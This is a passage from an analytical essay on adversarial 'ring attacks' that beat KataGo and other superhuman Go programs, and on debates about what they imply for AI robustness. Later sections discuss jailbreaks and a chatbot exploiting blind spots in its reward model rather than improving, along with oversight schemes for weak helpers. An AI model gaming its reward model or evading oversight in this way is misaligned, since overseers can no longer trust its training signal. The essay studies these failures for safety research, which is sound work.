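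The team concluded from this that convolutions were not the root cause and that self-play was more likely to be, which fits Gleave's earlier view that self-play explores too few ways of playing. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* leaves open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem. It also cites a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network that resisted ring positions better than a purely convolutional one but was still vulnerable.

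Gwern conceded in June 2024 that he seemed to have been wrong about convolutions, though he thought the attack on the transformer looked different. He also wondered whether the gift and atari attacks worked by delaying the disaster until it was too far ahead for the network to predict. Wu replied that the atari and transformer attacks were still ring attacks, and that the particular form an adversary used meant little. Rings vary in size, in the space inside them, in how firmly they are connected and in the liberties of every group nearby, and these features combine in a vast number of ways. Self-play explores ordinary fights between large groups fairly well, but too little of that learning carries over to rings. An adversary finds one or two of the remaining mistakes and gains nothing by finding more.

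The transformer result counts against the first half of Wu's original explanation, since a program can have this weakness without convolutions. But double counting may still be how KataGo's own network goes wrong. The result doesn't weaken the second half, about the shortage of examples, because large rings should be just as rare in a transformer's self-play. Wu had written in early 2023 that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

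He and the team disagree less on this point than the argument about convolutions suggests. If self-play produces too few ring-shaped groups and the network generalises poorly from those it sees, KataGo needs either to train on many more kinds of ring or to learn better from a few. The follow-up study proposes both. In *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team called it a "positive signal" that KataGo easily learned to resist any fixed attack.

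It is unclear how far KataGo has improved since, because no published test of the ring attack seems to cover a network newer than the one from May 2024. The main changes in KataGo 1.16.0, released in 2025, were a new way of generating training data, support for Apple's graphics software and bug fixes. KataGo 1.16.5, from May 2026, brought more bug fixes and better Mac support.

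## Whether Go programs are still superhuman, and what the results say about other AI

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in 2016. Lee later described AI as an "entity that cannot be defeated", and few people objected to calling the top Go programs superhuman until February 2023, when a person learned the ring attack and won with it unaided.

### Kellin Pelrine's wins

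Pelrine studied the adversary's game records and then played without computer help. According to FAR AI, he beat KataGo at 100,000 visits per move when it was running a new network that Wu had trained for a tournament and that should have been at least as strong as the one the adversary had trained against. He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits and won six of nine games against it at 4,096.

A reader asked whether Pelrine had faced a weakened KataGo, since the team had also tested the program at 10 million visits. A reply cited the team's estimate that KataGo is at least 500 Elo points ahead of the best humans by 512 visits. With a 500-point gap, the weaker player should win only about 5 percent of games, and at 100,000 visits the gap should be wider.

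On the KGS server, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest bot available there. In the game he lost, he captured the ring as usual, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone handicap, meaning the bot had nine stones on the board before his first move. FAR AI notes that a top human with that advantage would almost never lose to any human or program.

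Pelrine did far better against Leela Zero than the adversary had. An experienced player commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* had noticed that people rely less than the adversary does on KataGo's habits. They tend to choose set-ups that give any opponent few ways to escape by accident, and once they are winning they leave no chance of a comeback. Most people still use the attack less reliably against KataGo than the adversary does, and Pelrine is an unusually strong amateur. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* put him at about 6 dan, roughly an international master in chess.

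### What the word should mean

The essay's title states its author's conclusion from these games. An earlier version of the post described Go as "unsolved". Several commenters complained that a game is solved only when somebody has worked out the result of perfect play, which nobody had done for Go, and the author changed the title.

One of these commenters also had a more substantial complaint, that although people could carry out the strategy, a training program like KataGo's had found it, using a lot of computation. The author replied that this was ordinary preparation. Before playing Magnus Carlsen, the author would study Carlsen's openings with a computer and play any refutation it found, and it would be odd to say afterwards that the computer had beaten Carlsen. The commenter was not entirely convinced, and wrote that if you could query a simulator of Carlsen millions of times, it would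 be "pretty borderline" whether you were the one beating him.

The author seems right about who won the games. The commenter's point matters more for whether people would have found the weakness by themselves. One reader guessed that 100 good players testing 1,000 ideas could have found it within ten weeks. Gwern doubted this because Go players had experimented with strong open-source programs for about six years without finding it, even though many would have loved a way to beat them.

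In xutw21's Reddit thread, before the ring attack became public, Wu had suggested using the word "superhuman" more carefully. He thought the AlphaZero method produces superhuman play only in positions like those the program explored in self-play, and in a game as large as Go these may leave out important parts. His example was Mi Yuting's flying dagger, an opening in which the best moves lead to many rare shapes and unusually many branches. Leela Zero and ELF had explored too few of these branches and badly misjudged many of them, so a person who had learned the right lines could exploit the programs. KataGo avoided this only because Wu had added variations of the opening to its training.

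Wu added that such failures also occur in ordinary professional games. Perhaps once every couple of games, he wrote, KataGo examines tens of thousands of positions and still misses a major tactic that the players judged correctly. He suspected that human players sometimes reach kinds of positions that self-play would never produce.

By July 2024 Gleave and Wu were describing the programs in much the same way. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, a reprint of a Nature news report, Gleave said his team had started to say "typically superhuman". Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Their description fits the evidence better than the essay's title does, unless "superhuman" means able to beat every person who has prepared for that program.

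### Shin Jinseo and Ke Jie in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo two games to one, with a two-stone handicap. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5, the Hong Kong outlet 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

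In *go lives*, the game designer Frank Lantz describes a two-stone handicap as only a slight advantage, roughly one extra move at the start, but an extra move is worth a lot at this level. The Chinese report put Shin's head start at about 17 points, and the Hong Kong report put it at 18.5, with a 99 percent chance of winning. His final margins were smaller, so KataGo gained roughly 12 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third. On these figures, KataGo would probably have won both games without the handicap.

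Shin opened the second game with the flying dagger. His stated plan was to use a long, complicated opening to settle much of the board early and leave a stronger opponent less room to catch up, not to target a known blind spot. KataGo had also trained on this opening, and there is no sign that it misread the position or that Shin captured a ring in either win. The third game was mostly a quiet contest for territory. The match therefore gives evidence about KataGo's normal strength with limited time, but little about how easily someone can exploit it.

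Pelrine defeated KataGo three years before Shin did, although Ted Litchfield wrote in PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* that Shin was the first human to do so. In one of his games, Pelrine gave the handicap instead of receiving it.

Ke Jie, who lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in 2017, said in an August 2026 livestream that he could now beat the strongest AI by pretending to be an idiot, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He explained that researchers had set a very stupid AI against a very strong one, and that people then found they could play the same way. They make chaotic moves, and the program follows along and slowly loses, even with a nine-stone handicap in its favour. He called this finding a bug rather than winning by real strength, and wondered whether AI was really the god he had taken it for.

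This closely matches Pelrine's games, though the article is a user's upload and doesn't describe any particular game. Ke also said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known the trick in 2017, but nobody can check that now. AlphaGo may well have misjudged rings, as similar programs do, but the low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF suggest that "certainly" is too strong.

### Whether researchers already knew

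Some researchers who study systems of several interacting agents were unimpressed for a different reason from the Go players. One of Gleave's co-authors, commenting on the essay, quoted their view that the failure of simple self-play to produce unexploitable players is "textbook level material". The theory allows for such failures, but it cannot predict how severe they will be in a particular program or whether an attacker can find them. After seeing the ring attack, a LessWrong commenter on the workshop paper by Wang and colleagues found it "theoretically unsurprising" that self-play is exploitable, but thought it interesting that such a strong network made such severe errors. The commenter expected many machine learning researchers to be surprised.

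Gleave thought his team's result and the attack on AlphaZero by Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind were together strong evidence that the whole approach is vulnerable. Asked how he knew the two attacks were different, he said that a final board printed in an early version of the DeepMind paper didn't look like the result of capturing a large ring. He had encouraged the DeepMind team to release full games, but they had moved on to other work. His answer makes it unlikely that the DeepMind team had found the ring attack, but it doesn't rule out the pass attack.

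Li-Cheng Lan and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, advertised their results in xutw21's thread. They had found positions in which KataGo makes a mistake that an amateur would recognise and that doesn't depend on a dispute over scoring. Their method takes an existing position and adds one or two stones that shouldn't matter, so it doesn't show how an opponent could bring about these mistakes in a game.

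Gleave recalls that when he began the project, several people told him, "with varying degrees of tact", that he was wasting his time. About half of them thought he was extremely unlikely to find such a flaw. The other half thought that such flaws obviously existed and there was no point in demonstrating one. Both groups were usually very confident, and he later wished he had surveyed them. His informal recollection is not strong evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone already knew such flaws existed.

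Gleave had thought that a flaw was very likely to exist but had no idea how hard it would be to find. Some work on image classifiers, for instance, had shown that more training data makes them harder to fool. After the team blocked the pass attack, the next adversary made so little progress that they considered cancelling the run. They left it going because they had some idle processors, and a few days later the adversary started to win. Gleave said that because of the experiments, he now thinks robustness improves less with scale than he had believed.

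Gwern drew a gloomier lesson from how close the team had come to giving up. He argued that flaws may get harder to find as systems grow but remain easy to exploit once found, so an unsafe system could look safe for a long time. He also thought this favoured attackers over defenders, because an attacker can test a publicly available model repeatedly, whereas a hostile AI that keeps retraining itself would change between tests.

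### Whether it is a curiosity that developers will patch

Another commenter on Gleave's July 2023 post called the result "a curiosity at best". They expected new training to fix the weakness, since it seemed to come from how one type of network handles large rings.

A second commenter, who had helped exploit AlphaZero at the much simpler game of connect four in 2018, replied that fixing one flaw is little evidence of how many remain, and that few people have reason to keep looking for flaws in Go programs. The second commenter asked whether the first would bet at 1,000 to 1 that 50 researcher-years of searching would find nothing new, and wrote that people who expect such flaws to disappear with enough training should say which systems will be free of them and when. The first commenter answered that they had meant only this one vulnerability.

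By mid-2024 the evidence was against even that narrower prediction, since new ring attacks still beat both the retrained KataGo and the vision transformer. Better training may still fix the problem, but not as easily as the commenter had expected.

Gleave suspected that the disagreement was more about culture than facts. He wrote that any machine learning researcher would accept that adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a system fail, are a major problem that nobody will solve soon. In his view, researchers disagree about how far to adopt a "security mindset", the habit of designing a system on the assumption that someone is looking for its worst case.

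### Whether the lesson carries over to other AI

In the Reddit thread, Gleave granted that the result might not generalise to other domains. "We've got to start somewhere", he wrote, and he had chosen KataGo because he expected its ability and zero-sum training to make it one of the harder systems to break. If a program with those advantages can fail this badly, there is less reason to expect systems without them to be safe.

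Gleave found it a more compelling objection that the attacker had practised against a copy of the program that never changed than that the positions were unusual. He conceded that many real systems might learn from being exploited, but argued that unusual situations are bound to arise in real use.

Wu thought any general remedy would probably resemble search, in the broad sense of spending extra computation to check a first instinct. He pointed out that people misread optical illusions at a glance but correct themselves after a second or two of thought. Gleave was sympathetic but worried that most attention and money was going into making networks like GPT-3 larger. Many people who believed in scaling had told him that a network that reaches human level on average will also become as robust as a human, because it will have learned the right representation of the problem. He wrote the paper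 partly to show that this is false. He also noted that search is less useful where there are too many possible moves, or where nobody can simulate what will happen next.

The Go results are strong evidence against the claim that highly capable systems will also be robust. They are weaker evidence about whether much larger networks would be robust. Go programs use small networks because the search has to run them many times per move. Gwern estimated, by a rough analogy with image recognition, that these networks might be a thousand times too small to get rid of most such flaws. Nobody has trained a Go network anywhere near that large.

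The essay's author was more interested in what KataGo had failed to learn. Liberties are among the first things a beginner understands, and the author had been "utterly certain" that strong programs understood them too. The failure seemed to be evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to learn the same basic concepts. One commenter agreed that it was strong evidence against the idea. Another replied that the double counting Wu suspected is simpler than counting correctly. Programmers make the same mistake when they forget to record which points their code has already visited. If this is what happened, KataGo learned a nearly correct rule, which is less alarming than having no concept of liberties.

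Gleave told Nature in 2024 that if "we can't solve the issue in a simple domain like Go", there seemed little prospect of soon fixing jailbreaks, the prompts that get a chatbot to do things its makers trained it not to do. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, called the study of defences some of the strongest evidence so far that it is hard to make advanced models reliably behave as desired. Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign was more cautious about what the study meant for human superiority, and thought the most important lesson was that people do not fully understand the systems they build.

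Gleave's comparison is reasonable for the networks themselves, since it is much easier to define a mistake in Go than in conversation. It applies less well to a whole chatbot service, because a company can also filter requests, watch for attacks and ban users, while KataGo has to respond to whatever its opponent plays.

### Whether weak overseers matter

Gleave also worried about AI systems that help train other AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a chatbot's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. The chatbot then trains to get high scores from the reward model. If the reward model has blind spots like KataGo's, the chatbot may learn to exploit them instead of giving better answers. The July 2023 post therefore called for training methods that still work when the AI system helping with the training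 is faulty.

A commenter whom Gleave addressed as Ryan thought this was much less serious than it sounds. Whenever the chatbot finds a flaw in the reward model, people can rate the resulting bad answers and the reward model can learn from the ratings. A fragile reward model therefore needs more human ratings, which makes training less sample-efficient, and companies already have good commercial reasons to work on that problem. Ryan expected a similar argument to cover schemes in which AI systems help people judge difficult answers, such as debates between two models. He also saw little reason why exploiting a few flaws during training should change how the chatbot behaves elsewhere. He accepted that the lack of robustness is notable in general and has various other implications.

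Gleave conceded much of this and had moved towards Ryan's framing. He mostly agreed that in the ordinary case, where people keep rating new answers, the problem is one of sample efficiency. At worst the chatbot would move from one flaw to the next, which would make it "useless, but probably not that dangerous". He thought the effect on its behaviour elsewhere could be good or bad.

He still thought sample efficiency could be a very big problem. Suppose an answer can mislead the reward model in 20 ways, alone or in any combination. People need to make about 20 corrections if each one carries over to the combinations, but more than a million if they have to correct every combination separately. Gleave expected that solving the problem might change the growth in corrections from exponential to linear, not just save a fixed percentage. He added that he wouldn't call any model of the time aligned,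 and that companies would be under pressure to train on less reliable substitutes where human feedback works poorly.

Their main disagreement was over tasks too complex for people to judge, where nobody can supply the corrections that Ryan's argument needs. Gleave suggested that Ryan's best reply was that a helper could learn to answer "I don't know" when an input looks designed to fool it, and the oversight scheme could then deal with those cases separately. He thought this would be hard, but probably easier than making the helper fully robust, which he suspected was impossible.

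The nine rounds of training between KataGo and its adversaries were a similar loop. KataGo's quick recoveries fit Ryan's view, but the new ring attacks that usually followed support Gleave's worry that corrections don't carry over well. The experiment could not test the case they disagreed about most, because the rules of Go always determine who won.
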